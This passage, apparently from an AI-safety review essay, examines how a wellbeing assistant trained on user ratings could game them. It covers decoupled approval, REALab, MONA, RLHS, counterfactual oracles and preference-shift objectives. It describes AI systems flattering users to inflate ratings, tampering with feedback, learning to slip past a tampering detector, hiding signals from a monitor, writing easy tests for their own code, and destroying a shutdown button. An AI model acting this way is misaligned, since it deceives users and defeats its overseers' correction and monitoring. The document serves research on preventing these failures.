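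In the sleep example, suppose the assistant fixes the sleep problem half the time and compliments the user the other half. The user's true approval is 1.0 for fixing the problem and 0.2 for a compliment, but after a compliment, the user adds 1.5 to any rating they give.

| Action taken | Rating if asked about help | Rating if asked about a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Compliment | 2.5 | 1.7 |
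| Average | 1.75 | 0.95 |

A coupled assistant hears about help only after helping (1.0) and about compliments only after complimenting (1.7), so it learns to compliment. A decoupled assistant hears about each of them equally often after either action. Its averages are 1.75 and 0.95, which restores the true gap of 0.8. The compliment still inflates the user's ratings, but it inflates the rating of help as much as its own. (In causal terms, this is a special case of a path-specific objective, which counts only effects along chosen arrows.)

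### Why a shared offset drops out

The same result holds for any number of actions and any policy. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy picks query k, δ(k) the user's true approval of k, and c the offset, which depends on the action taken but not on the query. The user's rating is then δ(k) + c. A standard training method called policy gradients changes the policy's settings by an amount proportional to

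(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)

where ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to move the settings to make k more likely. Because the assistant samples the action and the query independently, the offset's average contribution is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k). That second average is always zero:

Σ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The effects of a bonus shared by every query therefore cancel out, leaving only the δ(k) part, which is the update that honest ratings would have produced. With two actions, the average push towards help is proportional to the gap between the ratings, which is +0.8 with decoupling and −0.7 without it.

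The proof doesn't require anyone to recognise flattery or know how much it inflates ratings. An offset of 15 would cancel just as an offset of 1.5 does, although large offsets make individual updates noisier and so slow learning. This is an advantage over putting limits on the offset, where the conclusion depends on the limits being right. But decoupling stops rewarding the compliment for its effect on the ratings without penalising that effect.

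Independence can also fail, less obviously, when ratings are pooled across months. Suppose the assistant gives compliments 90% of the time in January and 10% of the time in February, and help is rated 0.8 higher than compliments in both months. Most queries about compliments come in January, when ratings are inflated, and most queries about help come in February. Pooled over both months, compliments average 1.43 and help averages 1.27, so compliments wrongly rank above help.

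Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. To correct it, they give more weight to ratings of queries that the policy rarely picks. In a toy problem, they ran the method 100 times with this correction and 100 times without it. The right action was ahead for more than 80% of the training in 98 of the corrected runs and 15 of the uncorrected runs.

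### Compliments that make compliments look better

The proof assumes that an action shifts the ratings of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions mainly raise the ratings of the same action. They call such actions self-aggrandising. Suppose a compliment adds 1.5 to the user's rating of compliments and nothing to their rating of help. If the assistant pays compliments a fraction p of the time, the average ratings are:

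- help: 1.0
- compliments: 0.2 + 1.5p

Compliments score higher once p exceeds 0.8/1.5, or about 53%. Below that, training makes compliments rarer, which lowers their average rating further. Above it, training makes them more common until the assistant does nothing else. The outcome therefore depends on the starting policy. An assistant that flatters 5% of the time would learn to stop, while one that earlier training on thumbs-up ratings had made sycophantic might start above the threshold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could still hold if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

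Only the difference between the offsets matters. If a compliment added 1.5 to the rating of compliments and 1.0 to the rating of help, the difference of 0.5 would be too small to reverse the true gap of 0.8. Nobody has measured these differences for wellbeing assistants. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since the warm AI left people more inclined to seek AI companionship.

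A further problem is that an assistant that works through language may have to take an action in order to ask about it. A robot can ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a user has to read the message "You've coped remarkably well" to rate it, and so receives the compliment. Every query about a compliment would therefore add its own offset to the user's rating, whatever action the assistant took. Describing the message instead of showing it would probably weaken this effect.

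How the action is described matters even more for the comforting falsehood. If the user sees only "sleep this poor doesn't affect health", they may approve of it because they believe it. They would probably reject it if the description said it was false, but then someone other than the user would have to check the claim.

### The REALab experiment

The 2020 paper tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each rating the agent receives as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push or throw these blocks. In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each, then stood on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. A neural network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards stood in for the human rater and did not specifically penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as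 tampering if the rating the agent read from the blocks ever differed from the intended one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
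| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline for accidental disturbances. That agent gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the better decoupled agent tampered no more than an agent with no reason to tamper. Each figure averages only two training runs. According to Uesato and colleagues, the equal-offset assumption doesn't hold exactly in REALab, so the method evidently tolerates some violations.

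The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering. It worked well on a standard agent that had never encountered it, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A designer who penalises an assistant for detectable flattery could similarly end up with subtler flattery.

Most of the improvement over standard training came without decoupling. Coupled approval had already cut tampering to 18% or 26%, because an agent that maximises only the current rating has no reason to seek out the blocks. It tampered when they happened to lie on its way to the apples. A wellbeing assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, so it always has an opportunity to tamper while doing its job. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the platform, acknowledges that its feedback devices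 are less closely tied to the task than human interaction is in the real world, which makes tampering less likely. Decoupling may therefore matter more for assistants than the table suggests.

### Judging a plan instead of a result

The drawback is that the values of 1.0 and 0.2, which were originally effects on wellbeing, become the user's opinions of two proposals in decoupled approval. The proof shows that training will follow those opinions, but their accuracy is an assumption. Uesato and colleagues note that approval may be harder to give for actions the assistant doesn't take, because the rater has to imagine what would have happened.

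For a wellbeing assistant, users have to predict their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults predict each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and prompted them nine times a day to report how they felt. People overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. When predicting the whole week, they overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points compared with their reports during the week, but only by 8 compared with what they remembered at the end of it.

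Some of these errors are harmless: if a user overrates every proposal by the same amount, the error cancels for the same reason that a shared offset does. The user only needs to tell better proposals from worse ones. The participants had some ability of this kind. When they predicted feeling 10 points more positive than usual the next day, they felt 2.6 points more positive on average. But they were predicting how a day would go, not what an action would change, and someone may know that Monday will be miserable without knowing what would improve it.

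Errors that favour one kind of proposal are more serious. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 people named each morning the thing they were least looking forward to. It turned out to be less unpleasant than they had expected, by 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* describes an experiment on dividing resources in which 42 people overestimated how happy they would be if their offer was accepted, by 0.64 standard deviations. Users who made both mistakes would overrate a pleasant chat and underrate an awkward visit to the doctor.

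There is no general rule for correcting such errors, however. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find people underestimate their future feelings or predict them accurately. Part of the usual overestimate may also come from the questions, because researchers often ask about people's feelings in general when people are thinking of their reaction to one event. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes this as a continuing dispute. People also underestimate how rewarding deep conversations with someone they don't know well will be, according to research reviewed in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). An assistant trained on lonely users' approval might therefore suggest such conversations too rarely, even though they would help.

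People's acceptance of advice is also a poor guide to whether it improves their wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, so they evidently thought it was worth following, but their wellbeing was not measurably better than the hobby group's. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing, and 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice from the chat.

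Later wellbeing reports have the advantage that they can capture benefits nobody expected. A user who sees no point in running will rate it low as a proposal, even if it would have made them much happier. Later reports would eventually show that running worked, but they would also bring back the reward for influencing what the user reports.

### Approval without outcomes

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept this loss in return for safety. At each step, a rater judges how useful the agent's action is likely to be later, and training maximises only that step's reward. The rater judges the action the agent actually takes, as in coupled approval, but must not use the action's real consequences.

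In one of the paper's three experiments, a language model first rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on loans from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for some applicants than for others. With MONA it didn't, because the rewriting step received no reward for a good loan decision. In the other two experiments, MONA stopped a model from writing easy tests for its own code and stopped an agent in a grid world from blocking a camera to score twice.

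For a wellbeing assistant, MONA would remove the incentive to gradually influence a user over months, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. It wouldn't stop the compliment, which is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA can't solve, and their analysis shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval. Decoupling partly addresses this incentive, so the two methods could be used together.

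Checking how things turn out in order to improve the ratings can bring the incentive back, as another of the loan experiments shows. That experiment based approval for the rewritten application on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy also responded to the tone. In the same way, an assistant would again gain from influencing wellbeing reports if those reports helped determine how much approval its actions got.

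Replacing the user with a better forecaster can fail for a similar reason. Farquhar and colleagues imagine raters who consult a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. A model that perfectly predicted users' wellbeing reports would rate the compliment at 1.7 and help at 1.0, which would reproduce the original problem without anyone giving the compliment. The forecaster would have to predict wellbeing itself, and nobody has the wellbeing data to train it.

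There is little evidence yet on how well MONA works with imperfect raters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the camera task. In the earlier published results it built on, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best version didn't cheat either, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has hardly learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

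### Rating with hindsight

By contrast, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters should see what happens before they judge, because an AI can manipulate their forecasts. To avoid exposing people to real harm, they use a separate model to simulate the likely outcome.

The researchers trained shopping chatbots in this way and compared them with chatbots trained on immediate ratings. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings might tell a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had that resolution when none did. The one trained with hindsight said that none did. In a study, 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

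| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings did not reveal that one chatbot was misleading people. This is strong evidence against relying on approval from someone the assistant has just talked to. It is weaker evidence against decoupled approval, because the effect of a false claim could cancel out if the claim makes every option look better, but not if it makes only the assistant's recommendation look better.

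Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight encourages manipulation over several steps. They would rather keep foresight and find other ways to catch single misleading replies. The two groups mostly worry about different failures. For an assistant that tells a comforting lie about sleep, simulated hindsight looks more useful, because the user could see that their sleep had not improved and was affecting their health.

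Simulated hindsight works best when the outcome doesn't depend on what the AI said. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulating model's input, so that the chatbot's claims can't affect the result. That is easy when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, because the conversation doesn't change the answer. But a simulation of how a user will feel next month has to include the conversation, because the comfort the user took from it may be part of how they feel.

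## Can reward be based on reports the system could not influence?

Decoupled approval stops an assistant from gaining reward by inflating the rating of its latest action, but the assistant can still change the person who gives the ratings. A more ambitious idea is to score the assistant by standards it cannot change. These could be the standards the user really holds, which the assistant has to discover, or the ones the user would have held without the assistant's influence.

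### Choosing whom to ask

An assistant that asks users what they want and then acts on the answers is learning its goal while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The child treats the first answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child's goal becomes banking, which is easy to achieve and brings a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the goal becomes medicine, which brings a reward of 1.

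Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who maximises reward will ask the mother, even if asking her loses the child 1 point, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Yet whether the goal is to become a banker or a doctor, asking the father would score one point more. The child accepts a guaranteed loss because the choice of parent determines which goal it will be judged by.

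Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out such steering. Let h be the full record of what the agent did and saw, π its policy, μ a way the world might be, and R a reward function.

- A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent will end up with, Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h], is the same for every policy π.
- It is uninfluenceable if the agent only uncovers facts that already determine the reward function: P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

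The first sum runs over possible records and the second over possible worlds. Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what the parents might say.

| What the child knows | Effect of choosing a parent | Property |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Even odds either way, but the choice matters if they disagree | Unriggable, but influenceable |
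| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it makes the change, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

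Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the converse holds in a looser sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same average reward function after every record and therefore the same best policy. Even under this substitute process, the chess player's best policy would still be to swap the goals and lose. The substitute can also involve contrived goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. An uninfluenceable process therefore helps only if the designer cares about the facts it uncovers.

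### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid where the agent loses 0.1 points per step. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner, which adopts the first answer it receives, with a counterfactual learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

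| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

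The case where both parents would say "doctor" is the most worrying for a wellbeing assistant. Until the agent asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, so it can collect half the banker's reward. It can predict the answer, but it gets more reward by not asking. An assistant that learned users' goals this way might never ask someone whether they wanted to repair a difficult marriage, if it expected a yes and found other goals easier to satisfy.

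Under uninfluenceable learning, an agent has no incentive to steer the user's answer, but it still has an incentive to get one. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn more about their preferences. A wellbeing assistant could press someone about a bereavement because knowing how they felt would help it plan. Only a penalty in the reward itself, such as one for the user's distress at being questioned, would deter it. The assistant could also change the user's standards by accident. It would gain nothing from doing so, but it would have no particular reason to avoid it.

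Another drawback is that the designer must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence those people. They add that even "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and "parent".

### Treating reports as evidence

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The conceptually simpler one is direct learning, in which the agent's reward depends on the user's true standards. The agent never observes these standards, and the user's feedback is only evidence about them. For wellbeing, the unknown would include how well the user's life is going, and the report would be evidence of that. Inflating the report would not itself change how well the user's life is going, so an assistant that understood how reports arise would gain nothing by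 doing it.

In the rocks and diamonds grid, where a user can correct an agent's mistaken goal, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible, learns that it should collect diamonds, and does so. The agent would ignore an untrustworthy source of feedback added to the grid.

The agent can tell the two sources apart only because someone has told it how each produces its feedback. It needs a prior, which is a starting estimate of the user's standards, and a likelihood, which is a rule for how likely each answer is given the truth. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn the likelihood from its data, since it never sees the truth behind the answers. The designer has to supply it. A common choice is to assume that people pursue what they want roughly rationally, but that doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

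The sleep example shows how much rests on this. When the user answers 7.7 after a compliment, an assistant with the correct offset of 1.5 in its likelihood infers a wellbeing of 6.2 and prefers to fix the sleep problem, which would bring it to 7.0. If the designer put the offset at only 0.5, the assistant would infer 7.2 and prefer the compliment, and more reports wouldn't reveal the mistake. (What such a model of reporting has to contain is a subject in itself.)

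The assistant makes the opposite mistake if its likelihood attributes every cheerful answer after a conversation to politeness, because it will then disregard users whose lives have really improved. As a partial safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in how it learns, so that it doesn't resist when people replace a faulty likelihood with a better one.

The case for direct learning also requires the feedback to be private to the agent. Wellbeing reports aren't, since a low score can itself make someone feel worse or prompt a nurse to call. Even with a perfect likelihood, an assistant could therefore have reason to influence the answer because of its effects.

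### Scoring by the standards the user would have had

The alternative is a counterfactual reward function, which is based on the standards the user would have had if the agent had followed a fixed, safe baseline policy. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing a new one.

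Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a less abstract example. A robot at a concert hall is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later serve drinks. It earns 1 point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it sells to someone without. A human checks 1% of customers, and the robot loses a point if it got the wristband wrong. Two-thirds of the customers who look underage really are. Giving a wristband to a customer who looks underage therefore loses the robot less than a hundredth of a point on average, while selling that customer a drink earns it a whole point if they still have the wristband at the bar, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

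The remedy replaces "has a wristband" with "would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification". Handing out wristbands can't change whether that is true. Serving someone who looks underage now has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot serves only people who look old enough. Always asking for identification would be a poor policy because the robot loses a point each time it asks, but the robot never has to follow it. It only has to work out what would have happened if it had.

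For a wellbeing assistant, the same construction gives a diagram with two branches, known as a twin network:

```
What happens:          chosen actions  →  actual life  ──────────┐

├→  reward
What would have been:  safe actions  →  the user's standards  ───┘
```

Both branches share everything the assistant doesn't control, such as the user's temperament and the state of the economy. The chosen actions affect the reward only through the life the user actually leads. The user's real standards may still change, but they matter to the assistant only as evidence of what the standards would have been in the lower branch.

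Everitt and colleagues see an advantage over direct learning here, because the designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood. If the user's standards change according to patterns that are the same in both branches, the agent can learn those patterns from experience. In their grid, however, the standards are settings that a program can read. An assistant would have to infer a person's standards from their answers, so it would still need some account of how those answers arise.

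The construction also ignores changes of mind that the baseline policy would not have produced. If a user took up painting at the assistant's suggestion and now cares about it deeply, the assistant would still give painting no weight. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the construction isn't useful when people want to control an agent by what they do in the actual world.

### Predictions nobody reads

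An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, since a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors and so come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read what it said. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. If F is the true value and o the oracle's answer, the reward is:

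- −(F − o)² if the machine hides the answer
- 0 if people read it

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on them. The answer that maximizes its reward is the average value F takes when the answer stays hidden.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A published prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it was forecasting a world without its forecasts. (A forecast of 10.5 would have come true when published.)

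Once someone reads such an oracle's answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, and the forecast describes the wrong world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this as a basic flaw. It matters to an investor, but less to someone designing a reward, who wants to know what the world would be like without the system's influence.

A company could apply the idea by keeping a permanent control group, a few randomly chosen users with whom its assistant stays silent for a month before their wellbeing reports are collected. A predictor scored only on these reports would learn what people report without the assistant. These users would go without help, however, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. But the prediction is then only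 as good as that imagined world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes similar hypothetical questions, notes that if the scenario contradicts the training data, any probability can appear valid. For example, an assistant that had talked to every user every day would have little basis for predicting what they would report if it stayed silent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that gets no direct training signal from the consequences of using it, so training doesn't favour predictions for their effects. This would help keep a predictor of wellbeing reports from shaping the users it predicts. It would not make the reports accurate, because an honest predictor would still forecast a report of 7.7 after a compliment.

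### A report on another life, or a verdict on this one

Two different things could be called the report of an unaffected user. One is the counterfactual report, the answer the user would have given if the assistant had followed the baseline policy. It describes the life they would have led in that case. The other is the verdict that the unaffected user would give on the life they actually lead now. In the sleep example, with a baseline of doing nothing, the two come apart:

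| Action | Actual report | Counterfactual report | Unaffected user's verdict on the actual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the sleep problem | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Compliment before the questionnaire | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Comforting falsehood | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.9, if relief based on a false belief counts |

The counterfactual report is 6.0 whatever the assistant does, so rewarding the assistant for it would give it no reason to help anyone. Subtracting it from the actual report gives the total effect, which again includes the effect of the compliment. Only a reward based on the verdict gives credit for a real improvement without also giving credit for the offset.

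A counterfactual oracle can be trained to predict the counterfactual report, written R(0, W(0)) in the notation of mediation analysis, because some users go without the assistant. The verdict, R(0, W(1)), is the answer of someone who has the wellbeing the assistant produced but answers as if the assistant had done nothing, and nobody ever gives that answer. The difference between the verdict and the counterfactual report is Pearl's original version of the natural indirect effect, so rewarding the verdict requires the same untestable assumptions as estimating that effect, about how one person would respond in two situations at once.

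There are rough substitutes. A designer could see how reports changed among people whose sleep improved for a reason unrelated to the assistant, such as a noisy neighbour moving away. Or people who have never used the assistant could judge a description of someone else's life. But the people in the first group may differ from the assistant's users, and judges who only read about a life don't feel what it is like to live it.

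### Eight answers to whose standards should count

Even a perfect verdict from the unaffected user might be the wrong thing to reward, because some influence on people's standards is good for them. This is Carroll and colleagues' central challenge. In their model, an agent's actions can change both the world and the person's standards, and an objective has to specify which standards to use when scoring each step. They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often rules out helping.

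In their example of Bob, each conspiracy theory scores −100 with Bob as he is now and 100 once a single exposure has made him a believer. Being left alone scores 10 with Bob as he is now and −100 with the believer. Over three steps, the objectives compare as follows:

| Objective | Standards that count | Always leave alone | Always show theories | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those Bob holds at each step | 30 | 100 | Show |
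| Final | Those he holds at the end | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Initial | Those he holds at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would hold at each step without the system | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those he holds at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | 30 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Those he holds now, for one step only | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
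| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to hold | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leave alone |

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if every version of Bob considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because his present self scores it at −300 and doing nothing at 30.

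Six of the eight objectives can protect Bob, if the designer of the privileged objective picks Bob's present standards. But the initial and myopic objectives protect him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed them, a system under either objective would keep showing them to him. Under the initial objective, it would even convert him back if he lost his belief.

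### A patient who judges badly at first

Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. His payoffs are invented, and they are the same as Bob's. At first he gives −100 to each session in which the chatbot challenges those thoughts and 10 to each in which it doesn't. After one challenge he changes his mind and gives 100 to sessions with a challenge and −100 to sessions without one. Although the payoffs are the same, most people would want the opposite choice for Charlie from the one they want for Bob. Charlie stays unwell under the initial, natural-shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives. He is treated under the real-time and final objectives, for the same reason that Bob is converted under them.

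Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI trainer that nudges Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. They conclude that no general objective based only on payoffs and how standards change can get both kinds of case right, because both kinds have the same payoffs and changes. An assistant with such an objective would have to treat Bob and Charlie alike. The argument depends on leaving out what distinguishes them, such as whether the influence worked through false claims. A designer could add that information, but would then have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, which philosophers dispute.

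This is a serious problem for counterfactual reward functions. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, scoring by the standards the user would have had amounts to the natural-shifts objective. This works for Charlie if he would have changed his mind on his own. If he would have done so after the first session, challenging him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 10 − 100 − 100 = −190, so the chatbot gets credit for helping. If he would have stayed unwell without the chatbot, it gets no credit for helping, even though he needs it more in that case.

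Direct learning is closest to the privileged objective because it assumes that a person has one true set of standards to discover. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find them. Inferring them from behaviour requires correcting for people's biases, which earlier work has shown cannot in general be learned from behaviour. The alternative is to put the person in an ideal state of mind and ask them, but a real person may be unable to reach such a state. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, is omniscient.

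One could instead defend the real-time objective and accept that Bob is better off as a believer if the payoffs are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this adds up the scores of different selves as if they used the same scale. Bob's present self could block the conversion by answering −1,000 instead of −100, and the believer could answer with an even larger number. A hedonist has a better defence, because how Bob and Charlie feel at each moment doesn't depend on whose standards anyone applies. But the payoffs in the example and life-satisfaction reports are both judgments, so this defence doesn't cover them.

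Of the eight, ParetoUD is the hardest to criticize for causing harm, but it picks the default action in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. They suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also note that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Replies since 2025

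Later work has mostly accepted the challenge and tried to accommodate it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that treat a set of values, or a user's currently inferred preferences, as a permanent target. Following the changes is also difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that people's moral choices can vary over time, so a model trained on one snapshot may not predict their later decisions, and a designer has to distinguish a real change of view from inconsistency. The counterfactual approach has the same problem, because even a user the system had not influenced might answer differently from one month to the next.

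The most direct reply is *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which argues that ParetoUD is too conservative, since doing nothing always passes its test, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In its proposal, the system tries to increase its best estimate of the person's wellbeing over time, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit caps the conflict among the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, as they are at the end, would not much prefer a readily available alternative to what happened.

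Reflective endorsement lets the chatbot treat Charlie, who ends up glad of it, but it also lets the system convert Bob, who gives the outcome the highest possible score once he believes. To separate the two cases, Kanwal and Tran need their other requirements, that changes in a person's values be well grounded in evidence and that manipulation be limited. These would probably rule out Bob's conversion if what he came to believe was false. They would be harder to apply if an assistant had talked someone into expecting less from life without saying anything untrue.

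Kanwal and Tran also separate the assistant's actions from the structure of the interaction, including how the system frames options and asks for answers. They assign that structure to designers and institutions. The assistant then wouldn't choose when a wellbeing questionnaire appears or how it is worded, which would make the compliment less effective. However, the proposal is a sketch that nobody has tested on users. Its limits refer to the person's beliefs and preferences, which the assistant would have to infer from the same conversations and answers that it influences.

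## Can credit be limited to chosen causal paths?

A counterfactual reward function stops an assistant from gaining by changing the user's standards, because those changes no longer affect its reward. The same approach could work for other variables. A designer would draw the causal graph, choose the paths through which the assistant may earn credit, and leave the others out of the calculation. For a wellbeing assistant, the obvious path to leave out is A→M→R.

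### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, worked out an idea of Chris Olah's for doing this. An AI's action A affects a channel B and an outcome C. The AI should make the outcome as good as possible, but get no credit for what it does to the channel. Taylor's formula uses two separate draws. One action, A, comes from the AI's policy d and sets the channel. The other, A′, comes from a candidate policy d′ and affects the outcome in every other way. The candidate's score is the average value of the outcome:

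v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A from d, A′ from d′, B caused by A, and C caused by A′ and B

A policy d is optimal if no candidate scores higher than d. In the sleep example, the channel is the reporting process. If the assistant always pays the compliment, every candidate gets the 1.5 offset, so fixing the sleep problem scores 2.5 and paying the compliment scores 1.7. Always complimenting is therefore not optimal. If the assistant always fixes the problem, fixing scores 1.0 and complimenting scores 0.2, so always fixing is optimal.

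Sometimes no single action is optimal. Taylor's example is an AI that should make paperclips unless someone presses its shutdown button, in which case it should shut down.

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The AI presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
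| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and score 9. Under Taylor's formula, making 10 paperclips scores higher, because the AI treats the button as unpressed either way. But making 10 paperclips gets the button pressed, and shutting down would then score 10. Shutting down leaves the button unpressed, and making paperclips would then score 10. The only optimal policy is to choose between these two at random, with even odds. Each then appears to be worth 5, but the AI actually scores 0 every time, because people press the button whenever it makes paperclips and leave it unpressed whenever it shuts down. A wellbeing assistant would have this problem only if users' answers changed which action was best.

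In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant that gives the channel a fixed distribution independent of the AI's policy. A commenter objected that this distribution may not match reality. If the distribution implies that nobody will press the button, the AI has no reason to check whether someone has.

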